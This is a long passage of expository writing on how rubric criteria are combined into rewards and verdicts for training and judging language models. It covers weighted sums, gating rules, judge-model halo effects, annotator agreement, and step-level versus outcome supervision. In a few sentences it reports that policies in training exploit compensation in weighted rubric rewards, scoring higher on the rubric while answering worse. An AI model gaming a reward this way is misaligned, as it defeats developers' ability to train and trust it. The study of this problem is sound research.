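The forum can vote on the two conditions and then apply the rule (the premise-based procedure), or it can vote on the verdict directly (the conclusion-based procedure). *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that when a rule requires every condition, the premise-based procedure accepts every case that the conclusion-based one accepts. Under such a rule, pooling observations will therefore find at least as many violations as pooling verdicts. When a rule forbids any of several features, pooling verdicts will find at least as many violations as pooling observations. For example, if three moderators each see a different forbidden feature, a vote on verdicts removes the post, but a vote on features does not, because only one moderator saw each feature.

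Neither procedure is always more accurate. Suppose each moderator is right about each condition 80% of the time, independently. If the post meets both conditions, the moderators catch the violation 80% of the time by voting on the conditions and 70% of the time by voting on verdicts. If it meets only one, they wrongly find a violation 9% of the time by voting on the conditions and 7% of the time by voting on verdicts. The choice again depends on whether the forum considers it worse to miss a violation or to find one where there is none.

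A forum that wants to match the majority's verdicts can keep each person's answers together, apply the rule to each set, and only then take the vote. Balagopalan and colleagues did this, so the dilemma can't have caused the gap they found. This method can't be used when different people check different features, which is a natural way to divide up a long form.

A better voting method would not remove the conflict entirely. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) notes that the problem affects every procedure that meets certain desirable conditions, not just majority voting. Voting only on the verdict also leaves the group without an agreed reason for it. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) suggests that a verdict alone may be enough in law but not for judgment aggregation in general. A forum that has to tell users what they did wrong would need more than a vote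 on the verdict.

### Minor merits and a major fault

If the painkiller rubric has weights of 5 for the correct dose limit, 3 for the liver risk, 1 for advice to see a doctor and 1 for politeness, an answer that gets only the limit wrong scores 5 out of 10, the same as an answer that gets only the limit right. Under the weights used for answers A and B, the answer with the wrong limit would score higher, 0.63 to 0.37. This effect, called compensation, lets credit on some criteria make up for failure on another, even where nobody would accept the trade.

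In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues told the language model that wrote their medical rubrics that an answer missing an essential criterion is invalid, but their weighted sum deducts only that criterion's share of the reward. One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the safe first treatment is about 150. With the weights they used in training, an answer that met every criterion except recommending the safe amount would still get 81% of the reward.

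A better rule can fix this. Raising the weight of the dose limit from 5 to 6 would break the tie in the right direction. Liu and Wang's rule counts hard requirements before softer qualities, which protects all the hard requirements as a class, although meeting one can still make up for missing another. A developer could also use a strict gate, which gives no credit for dependent criteria if an essential one fails. But then one mistake by the checker can remove credit the answer deserved.

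Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tested a softer gate. For each rubric, a language model marks which criteria depend on others. If criterion i depends on criterion j, its credit becomes

$$q_i = p_i\,\bigl[q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda\bigr]$$

where p_i is the judge model's estimate that the answer meets criterion i, q_j is the adjusted estimate for criterion j, and λ is the share of credit that survives if j fails. They set λ to 0.6 for a weak dependency and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 when criterion i applies only if j holds.

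For instance, advice on spacing painkillers through the day is of little use if the answer gives the wrong daily limit. Suppose the judge is 90% sure that the answer contains the advice but only 40% sure that the limit is correct. A plain sum counts the advice at 0.9, a strict gate counts it at 0, and the soft gate with λ = 0.2 counts it at 0.47. If the limit is actually correct, the soft gate has kept about half of the credit for the advice.

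Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each rule and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Aggregation rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft gate | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| Plain sum, with the dependencies written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |

The strict gate did worse than the plain sum, presumably because the judge's estimates were too unreliable for all-or-nothing decisions. In the last row, rewording the criteria to say when they apply achieved slightly more than half of the soft gate's improvement without changing the formula. Much of the formula's apparent weakness may therefore come from how the criteria were worded.

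### A fixed sum or one overall score

The alternative to a formula is to let the judge model combine the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Having the judge read the whole rubric and give one score worked best overall. It beat a judge without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed sums as easier to interpret and control, but "brittle" and hard to tune.

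GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the medical gain may partly reflect that model's own preferences. This objection applies less to the multiple-choice result. Labelling criteria as essential, important or optional seems to have contributed little. In a further HealthBench experiment, the trained model scored 37.2% when the rubrics included these labels and 38.8% when they didn't. Training on the essential criteria alone gave 34.9%, so the other criteria helped.

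*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates the combining step more cleanly, by keeping the medical criteria word for word and changing only how they become a reward. It then scores the trained models on criteria that physicians wrote and that played no part in training:

| Reward built from the same criteria | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Groups that count only if every criterion in them holds | 34.9 |
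| One overall score from a judge that reads the list | 36.7 |
| No training | 54.1 |

Changing the weights in the sum made no real difference (25.3). All three rewards left the model worse on this measure than it was before training, because a policy in training can exploit compensation, but the sum worsened it the most. In science, where the criteria require substantive derivations, neither alternative to the sum recovered more than 3.2 points.

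*From Structure to Validity* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Neither changing the weighting scheme nor combining the scores in stages gave consistent gains when the criteria and the judgments on them were held fixed, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. The results are compatible if the rules for combining scores mostly agree on ordinary answers. Training a policy against a rule is a harsher test than grading answers with that rule, because the policy can move towards the unusual answers on which the rules disagree.

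An overall score avoids the plain sum's errors by leaving the trade-off to the judge, but the judge may make a poor one. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* gave six judge models the exact criterion scores for pairs of responses, so the models didn't have to observe anything themselves. They judged every pair correctly when one response was at least as good on every criterion or the two were equal. But on 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted and no stated trade-off settled which response was better, they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. In 577 cases the choice stayed the same when the order changed, and all of those choices followed a majority rule that the test explicitly banned. A judge that only counted criteria would prefer the painkiller answer with the wrong dose limit, three criteria to one.

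### Equal weights, unequal influence

A formula can also hide a trade-off. Judge models often give each criterion a continuous score, such as the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". Suppose the judge is less confident about dose limits than about tone, so it scores a correct limit 2 and a wrong one −2, but a polite answer 10 and a curt one −10. With equal weights, a curt answer with the correct limit averages −4, and a polite answer with the wrong limit averages 4. Tone has five times as much influence as the dose limit, although nobody chose to give it more weight.

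Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call the difference between a criterion's average score when it is met and when it isn't its reward gain:

$$\Delta_k = E[D_k \mid \text{met}] - E[D_k \mid \text{not met}]$$

where D_k is the judge's score on criterion k. A weight of w_k then has an effective size of w_k Δ_k. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes the opposite case, in which a text with one mistake and a text with ten can both score above 0.9. Such a criterion hardly affects the ranking, so the method spreads the scores out within each group of answers before combining them.

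The natural repair is to rescale every criterion to the same gain. Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, which a developer would not normally have, and it made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's random errors on that criterion along with the useful signal. Limiting extreme scores worked better:

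| Scores that enter the sum | Right order, Mistral-7B | Right order, Qwen3.6-27B | Best answer on top, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.3% | 84.9% | 96.2% |
| Yes or no | 31.4% | 62.8% | 95.0% |
| Probability | 74.6% | 85.1% | 96.6% |
| Extremes clipped | 77.2% | 85.4% | 97.4% |

Yes/no labels do badly at ranking all the answers, largely because they leave many tied. With the stronger judge, they are only about a point worse at finding the best answer. Replacing the weaker judge with the stronger one raised accuracy by almost ten points, far more than clipping did.

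This test ranks answers by how many criteria each one meets and treats that order as correct. It therefore measures how well a score recovers the observations, not how well the observations reproduce anyone's verdict. Because the test counts every criterion equally, it is not surprising that the benchmark's official importance weights lowered accuracy in four of ten settings.

### Checking one criterion at a time

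When a judge reads the whole rubric at once, its verdict on one criterion may affect its verdict on another. For example, the warm tone of answer B might make its dose limit seem more trustworthy. Psychologists have documented this halo effect in human ratings since 1920, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites it as a reason for having judge models take one criterion at a time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) says a judge should ideally give the same verdict on a criterion whichever other criteria appear beside it.

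Separate checks also preserve more information than an overall comparison does, especially about minor criteria. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the calculation in *Rubric Curriculum RL* implies that a close overall comparison preserves a quarter of the information about the dose limit but only a hundredth of that about politeness.

The experiments are less clear than the theory. On HealthBench, *Rubric Curriculum RL* improved a small model's score by 8.3% when the judge scored the whole rubric at once and by 13.4% when it scored each criterion separately. But the second version also introduced the criteria gradually during training, which may explain the difference. On short stories, the same change brought no benefit. The model trained on whole-rubric scores won 57.5% of comparisons with the original model, and the one trained on separate criteria won 55.7%.

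*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, found that asking about each criterion separately could make judgments less accurate. Across twelve judges that had to explain themselves, it lowered macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts rare and common labels equally, by 3.0 points. Without explanations, the loss was only 0.2 points. Developers therefore can't assume that separate questions give more accurate observations. Seeing the other criteria may help a judge understand what each one is for, or stop it from marking the same fault twice.

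### What no rule can recover

An aggregation rule has only the form to work with. If two posts produce identical forms and people would remove one and keep the other, every rule will get at least one of them wrong. More generally, if f is a completed form and v is 1 when people would find a violation and 0 when they wouldn't, the lowest error rate that any rule can reach is

$$\sum_f P(f)\,\min\bigl\{P(v=1\mid f),\; P(v=0\mid f)\bigr\}$$

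Suppose a hundred posts have the same recorded answers, and people would remove 70 of them. A rule based only on those answers must treat all the posts alike, so the best one removes them all and makes 30 mistakes. Three yes/no questions allow only eight sets of answers, so cases like this are likely to be common. Probability labels help because they separate posts that yes/no answers would not. Adding a question, such as whether the target of an insult is a public figure, helps in the same way.

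A formula that combines observations can't make up for a criterion that nobody checked. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limit, and that it doesn't handle criteria that are alternatives to each other. Scoring errors cause a related problem. Fan and colleagues argue that no rule that uses only a judge's scores can guarantee the correct ranking, because the criteria an answer really meets can't be determined from those scores.

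The change in people's observations when they know the rule is harder to classify. If annotators always reported 15 points too many violations when they didn't know the rule, the forum could subtract 15 points. But the gap varied widely between meals, pets, clothes and comments, and between individual photographs. A forum would have to estimate the correction for its own rules and posts, which would require verdicts on at least a sample of those posts.

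## Which question do annotators answer more reliably?

A sample of verdicts can correct an aggregation rule only if the verdicts are reliable. Two moderators often disagree about the same post, and a moderator who sees it again a month later may decide differently. Researchers usually measure reliability as agreement, because they can do so without knowing the correct answer. That also makes agreement easy to over-interpret, since annotators who all make the same mistake agree perfectly.

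### Whole answers or single sentences

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares physicians' ratings of whole answers with their ratings of individual sentences. The study used 100 questions that patients had asked on a health app, each with three answers, from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B. Three of six physicians rated each answer and up to six randomly chosen sentences from it. Each time, they rated how far they agreed that the text matched current medical knowledge, addressed the patient's question and communicated risks.

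| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Agreement on communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |
| Average time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |

The ranges come from scoring the sentence ratings both directly and after converting them into a single yes or no for the answer.

Bologna and colleagues suggest that sentence ratings suit features whose evidence is all in one place. A claim about a drug is right or wrong wherever it appears. Relevance depends on the surrounding text, so a sentence about how the liver breaks down a painkiller may look like a digression until the next sentence explains that this is why the dose is limited. Risk communication is hard to judge in both formats because the annotator has to notice what is missing. For this, they suggest trying a checklist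 that replaces "does it communicate risks?" with questions such as "does it mention liver damage?"

The gain on correctness is probably smaller than it looks. The measure of agreement is Randolph's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where p is the share of cases on which two raters agree and k is the number of categories, here three. It assumes that people answering at random would use each category equally often. But the physicians called nearly everything correct, with average ratings of about 0.97 for sentences and 0.88 for whole answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two physicians each mark 97% of sentences correct and the rest incorrect, choosing which at random. They would agree 94% of the time, for a kappa of 0.91. At 88%, their kappa would be 0.68. Much of the improvement could therefore come from single sentences giving physicians less to disagree about. The same effect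 may exaggerate the drop for relevance, because sentences got lower relevance ratings than whole answers did.

The scores themselves are better evidence for sentence ratings. When physicians rated whole answers for correctness, answers written by other physicians scored only 0.78, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4's and 0.93 for Llama's. The physicians' answers scored 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. They were also the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for quality. That is plausible, but sentence ratings have a flaw too, since an answer can omit something vital without containing a false sentence.

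The physicians also rated six answers a second time. They repeated their own judgments of correctness 86% of the time when they rated individual sentences and 97% of the time when they rated whole answers, but six answers are too few to show much.

This experiment varied the amount of text each label covers far more than it varied whether annotators evaluate or observe. The physicians answered the same three questions in both formats, and "is this medically correct?" is close to an observation in either. The experiment is good evidence for asking about facts at the point in the text where they occur, but it does not test whether annotators answer "which answer is better?" less reliably than "what limit does it state?"

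### Steady totals from unsteady parts

At first sight, a study of student essays favours overall judgments. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, analysed ratings of 631 answers by German students to tasks in economics and medicine. Two to five trained raters had checked each answer against a list of criteria. Their agreement on the overall score was between 0.57 and 0.75, depending on the task, which was higher than for many of the individual criteria. (The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.)

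No rater gave an overall score, however. It is the average of each rater's criterion ratings, so the result is about what a rule can do with inconsistent observations. Averaging cancels out some of the errors, and the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used for this since 1910, estimates how many:

$$R = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the reliability of one criterion, k is the number of criteria and R is the reliability of their average. In a task about nudging people to save energy, the six criteria in the overall score had an average agreement of 0.31. The formula predicts 0.73 for the overall score, and the actual figure was 0.65. The formula assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality and that a rater's errors on them are independent. Averaging the criteria doesn't remove the error of a rater who is strict on all of them.

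Agreement on single criteria ranged from about 0 to 1. It was often high when raters judged whether a student had named a particular thing. In a task about a spider bite, for example, agreement on three of the treatments was above 0.9. Agreement on coherence, which raters scored from 0 to 3, was between 0.23 and 0.64. But yes/no questions did not always produce high agreement. Agreement on whether the student reached a clear conclusion was 0.54 in one economics task and 0.04 in another, apparently because one rater understood the question differently.

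Unlike Randolph's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha can fall close to zero because of a few disagreements when almost every answer gets the same label. In a task about a pilots' strike, raters agreed unanimously on whether the student had made a serious attempt for 93% of answers, yet alpha was only 0.15. Agreement figures are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different measures.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which people gave both overall verdicts and narrower ratings. For one set of chatbot answers, three experts gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 5 and also answered yes/no questions about whether it followed each part of the instructions. The rankings based on these two kinds of label had a Kendall's tau of 0.53. If there were no ties, that would mean they put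 about 77% of pairs in the same order. For school essays, tau was between 0.59 and 0.68, but there the overall marks and the criterion ratings came from different people using partly different criteria. These figures measure how far the two kinds of label diverge, but can't be used to tell which is more accurate.

### Formulas against expert judgment

Psychologists have long compared the two approaches in cases where the outcome eventually becomes known. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed studies in which experts and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as a student's later grades. Cremieux, in *The Holistic Judgment Conceit*, quotes Meehl's comparison with a supermarket checkout, where the clerk adds up the prices instead of looking at the heap and guessing the total.

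*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) counted 136 such studies, in which the formula was almost always at least as accurate as the expert. A later meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formula's average advantage at about 10%. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

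Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), argued that formulas beat expert intuition even when they weight every variable equally. One of his examples predicts whether a marriage is happy by subtracting how often the couple argue from how often they have sex. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, recounts that in one dataset all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples did the reverse.

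Equal weights work well when good qualities tend to occur together. Suppose two features vary equally widely and have a correlation of 0.5. A score that weights one three times as heavily as the other has a correlation of 0.96 with an equally weighted score. If the correlation between the features is −0.5, so that more of one usually means less of the other, the correlation between the two scores is only 0.76. The painkiller answers fit this second case, since the correct answer is curt and the warm one is wrong.

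This literature is good evidence that people combine information inconsistently. It is weaker evidence that people observe better than they judge, because the formulas often used human judgments, such as interviewers' ratings, as inputs. Comparing a formula's accuracy with a person's also requires an outcome to check both against, such as a student's later grades. No later outcome shows whether a reply to a worried patient was considerate. If the annotators' verdict is itself the standard, a formula cannot be more accurate than that verdict.

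The US National Institutes of Health had refused to have reviewers rate proposals criterion by criterion, on the grounds that nobody had compared this format with overall ratings on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) therefore compared the two in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. They asked people at conferences to give each talk either one overall rating or a rating on each of five criteria. Criterion ratings were more reliable in four of six sessions, significantly so in three. They were also more reliable for posters, but not significantly. Some advantage is to be expected, because five ratings contain more information than one. The criterion ratings were also still opinions, for example about how clear the talk was.

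Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, had people rate colleges both overall and on separate attributes, and also choose between them in pairs. The sum of a person's separate ratings predicted their choices better than their overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60. Participants still preferred to give overall ratings. One hypothesis was that an overall rating makes it easier for people to count something appealing that shouldn't matter. In a third experiment, which involved rating job applicants, people generally did distinguish more sharply between the most and least relevant information when they gave separate ratings.

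*An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (1997) found that whether splitting a judgment up helped depended on how success was measured. It checked whether split and holistic judgments matched each other, whether they stayed stable over time and whether they matched an objective criterion.

### Comparing essays instead of marking them

Most verdicts for reward models are comparisons, which avoid one problem with overall marks. A teacher who marks too harshly gives every essay too low a mark, but the harshness need not change which of two essays the teacher prefers. In what education researchers call comparative judgement, teachers see two pieces of work at a time and choose the better one, usually without a detailed marking scheme. A statistical model such as Bradley–Terry then turns the choices into a scale.

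*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 49 such assessments. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. Each comparison covers two pieces, so a school with 100 essays would need 500 to 700 comparisons to reach 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach 0.90. Software can reduce the work by pairing essays that seem close in quality, but *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley, 2015) found that this inflates the reported reliability.

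These figures describe a ranking that pools many teachers' choices, so they don't mean that two teachers would usually agree about one pair. Preference data for a reward model typically contains far fewer judgments of each answer. In InstructGPT's data, an answer in a ranking of nine took part in eight comparisons, but a single contractor made all of them.

Comparisons can pick up differences that ratings miss, as when HelpSteer2-Preference's annotators consistently preferred one of two answers they had rated equally helpful. Comparing may help language models too. Baumartz and colleagues' review of essay scoring cites work by Shibata and Miyamura in which models that compared pairs of essays usually scored them better than models using other prompting methods. But seeing two answers side by side may matter more than having to choose between them. RankME, an earlier study of machine-written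 text, got the best agreement by showing annotators several outputs together and asking them to rate each one separately.

### First impressions and second thoughts

Ratings on different criteria are independent only to the extent that the annotator judges each criterion separately. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), Edward Thorndike examined officers' ratings of the men under them and found that ratings of different qualities were too closely correlated. For instance, ratings of physique correlated at 0.31 with ratings of intelligence and 0.39 with ratings of leadership. Thorndike concluded that officers let their general impression of each man influence every rating, an effect he called a halo.

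People seem not to notice when their overall impression of someone affects how they rate specific traits. For *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two interviews with the same college lecturer, who had a foreign accent. Students who saw him behave warmly mostly found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw him behave coldly mostly found them irritating. The students denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings.

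Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found something similar when crowdworkers checked chatbot answers for ten kinds of error. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes included an answer that the model had given to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. This kind of halo effect correlates a rater's errors across criteria, so averaging the criteria removes less of the error than the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

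Judge models can have the same problem. When Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o answer all the yes/no questions about a chatbot response at once, it answered yes to nearly all of them, and its tau with the human ratings was only 0.17. Asking each question separately raised this to 0.46. On essays, the difference was much smaller, and asking all the questions at once sometimes gave the higher tau.

Verdicts can also change when people think about features first. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. In a second study, some students evaluated every attribute of every psychology course before choosing courses,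 much as an annotator fills in a rubric. Their choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who just chose. Wilson and Schooler argue that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter. The experiments show that asking for reasons changes the answer, although experts are a questionable standard for which jam a student ought to enjoy.

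Harford gives the same warning about the marriage formula. One woman decided to file for divorce after doing the sums, and he advises researchers to ask couples how happy they are before asking them to count.

In Hosking and colleagues' study, the overall scores of people who had just checked an answer for errors followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't. Whether this is a distortion depends on what the scores are for. A clinic might want its annotators to think about the dose limit before choosing an answer, but a developer who wants people's unprompted preferences should ask for the overall judgment first. The order of the questions made little difference in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because annotators already knew from the rule which features mattered.

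### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They instructed several language models to answer either cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for factual errors, and the researchers did the same more carefully.

| Tone of the answers | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
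|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, crowdworkers reported fewer errors while the researchers found more. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone, so the rise in the errors they found could be chance. But for assertive answers, the gap between the two groups is too large to be chance. If the sample was typical, crowdworkers caught at most about one in eleven of the errors in those answers.

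Annotators made these observations in response to a narrow yes/no question, with instructions to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. Asking for a verdict would not have avoided the bias, because overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Factual errors lowered those scores much less than refusals did. A developer who wants accurate answers therefore has reason to ask about facts separately, but also needs annotators who will check them.

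In an earlier part of the study, the crowdworkers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues call good. (They used Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure.) Agreement can stay high when most people overlook the same mistakes. Suppose every annotator's score contains the truth, a bias b that all annotators share, and an individual error with standard deviation σ. If n annotators score an answer and the developer averages their scores, the expected squared error is

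$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Hiring more annotators reduces the effect of their individual errors, which have standard deviation σ, but not the bias b that they share. If everyone overrates confident answers by one point and σ is also one point, a single annotator is typically off by 1.41 points and the average of ten annotators by 1.05. Agreement between annotators depends only on σ, so it can't be used to detect b.

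Judge models provide an extreme case. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), models that marked one group of questions without a rubric gave nearly every answer about 0.85 out of 1. Their scores varied less between repeated runs than on the study's other three groups because they hardly distinguished good answers from bad.

Low agreement between annotators isn't always a fault, since people may disagree because they have different values. But if two annotators disagree about a drug's dose limit, at least one of them is wrong, and checking the drug's leaflet will reveal even a mistake they both made.

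### When experts write their own rubrics

Studies of agreement on criteria nearly always give everyone the same list, which hides any disagreement about what should be on it. In their benchmark of business-school cases, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) had three experienced graders each write their own checklist and mark the same answers with it. The graders often gave the same answer different marks, although all three marked only ten of the answers. Yet when shown the automatically generated checklists, they rated every one acceptable or mainly acceptable.

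Experts seem to find it easier to accept a rubric than to come up with the same one themselves. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, a second expert reviewed each finished rubric and agreed with the first on 93.9% of the validity judgments. But reviewing a list of sensible criteria doesn't require an expert to consider what is missing.

Language models write inconsistent rubrics too. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three rubrics for each programming task. The rubrics were almost the same length, averaging 10.4 to 10.5 criteria, but scores for the same code varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgments with one rubric. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 to 0.25 when each judge wrote its own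 rubric, and about 0.59 when they all reused the same one.

A shared rubric is still useful because the team can settle a disagreement once instead of each annotator settling it alone. But if three graders would write checklists that give the same answer three different marks, high agreement among annotators using one of those checklists shows only that they can follow it.

### What it costs, and what to ask

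Bologna and colleagues paid their physicians $25 an hour, so it cost about $1.66 to have one physician rate a whole answer and $3.19 to have one rate its sentences. With three physicians for each of 300 answers, the total is roughly $1,500 for whole-answer ratings and $2,900 for sentence ratings. The physicians found sentence ratings harder, but reported less frustration with them and were no less confident.

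Rating only three sentences reduced the time to about what it takes to rate an answer as a whole, and the results correlated above 0.8 with those from rating six. This is a sensible way to save time when measuring how accurate a chatbot is on average, but it is riskier when each answer needs its own reward. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer gives a dangerous dose, a random sample of three will miss it five times in eight.

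Hosking and colleagues paid annotators £0.30 to give overall scores to a pair of answers and £0.60 to check the pair for errors. In their second experiment, the £0.60 covered fourteen yes/no answers as well as two overall scores, so each label was much cheaper. But observations took no longer than verdicts in the experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Balagopalan and colleagues. Both pay and time seem to depend mostly on how much reading and checking a question requires.

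For the clinic's chatbot, the evidence suggests a different question for each feature:

| Feature | Question for the annotator | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limit | What limit does this sentence state? | The annotator never sees the sentence that matters |
| Liver warning | Does the answer mention liver damage anywhere? | The checklist omits some other risk |
| Relevance | Does the answer as a whole deal with the patient's question? | A longer answer looks more relevant |
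| Politeness | Which of these two answers is more considerate? | Both answers may be rude |

Annotators can answer the first two questions just by reading carefully, once a pharmacist has supplied the correct limit and the list of risks. A confident tone is also less likely to influence their labels, because they only have to copy down a number or look for a mention of the liver.

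## What grading steps instead of final answers has shown

Labels on small parts of an answer have been studied longest in mathematics. Researchers compare process supervision, which labels each step of a solution, with outcome supervision, which labels only the final result. People who favour training on observations often cite this work because step labels are narrow and show where a mistake is, and because models trained on them have often done better.

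The parallel is imperfect, because in mathematics the easily checked fact is usually the final answer. A program can confirm that the answer is 14, but a person or a model has to judge the steps that led there. How close that judgment comes to an observation depends on the labelling instructions. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had annotators mark the first step that was false or that would have to be undone to reach the right answer. Two later sets of instructions asked for a broader verdict on each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), annotators gave a positive label only to steps that were "correct and reasonable", and could give a neutral one to a valid step that was a poor suggestion. The instructions for *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects, also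 require a good step to be insightful.

Step labels outside mathematics can be more factual. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) deals with machine-written medical notes, whose errors include an invented treatment and an omitted MRI scan, both of which a reader can check against a record of the visit.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems with whole-number answers. They measured how often a model's final answer was wrong, and how often a correct answer was reached through reasoning with at least one faulty step. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained only on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the correct answer, 12.

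| Training of the model | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for correct final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of people's solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of people's solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of people's solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

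The bottom half of the table isolates the effect of step labels, and the difference there is small. Annotators checked only 200 problems per model and often disagreed, so a gap of 0.9 points in faulty reasoning means little. Uesato and colleagues also had only 1,560 solutions with step labels, and a larger set might have helped more. The usual summary of this experiment, that both kinds of supervision gave similar accuracy but process supervision gave sounder reasoning, rests on the top half of the table. The "process" model there had learned from solutions that people wrote out in full, without step labels.

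Outcome labels did so well because the reward model trained on them learned to predict the step labels better than the outcome labels themselves, matching them 85% of the time compared with 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the final answer and compare it. Training a policy against this reward model, instead of directly on final answers, cut the share of correct answers that contained a faulty step from 12.4% to 5.5%. So a reward model trained on outcome labels can learn to check the facts behind them, at least in arithmetic, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold in other subjects.

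### 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems and far more labels. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The resulting process reward model estimates the probability p_t that step t is correct, and scores a solution with T steps by multiplying these together:

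$$s = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

A solution's score is the product of its steps' estimated probabilities of being correct, so a ten-step solution with every step at 95% scores only 0.60. The team used the scores to pick the best of many finished solutions and did not train a policy to maximize them.

The step-trained model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports a gain of about 8% over outcome supervision, or roughly six percentage points. Today's best models solve far harder problems, so only the comparison is still of interest, but the two models' training data differed in more than the type of label. The outcome-trained model learned from about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the people labelling steps mostly saw wrong solutions that looked convincing.

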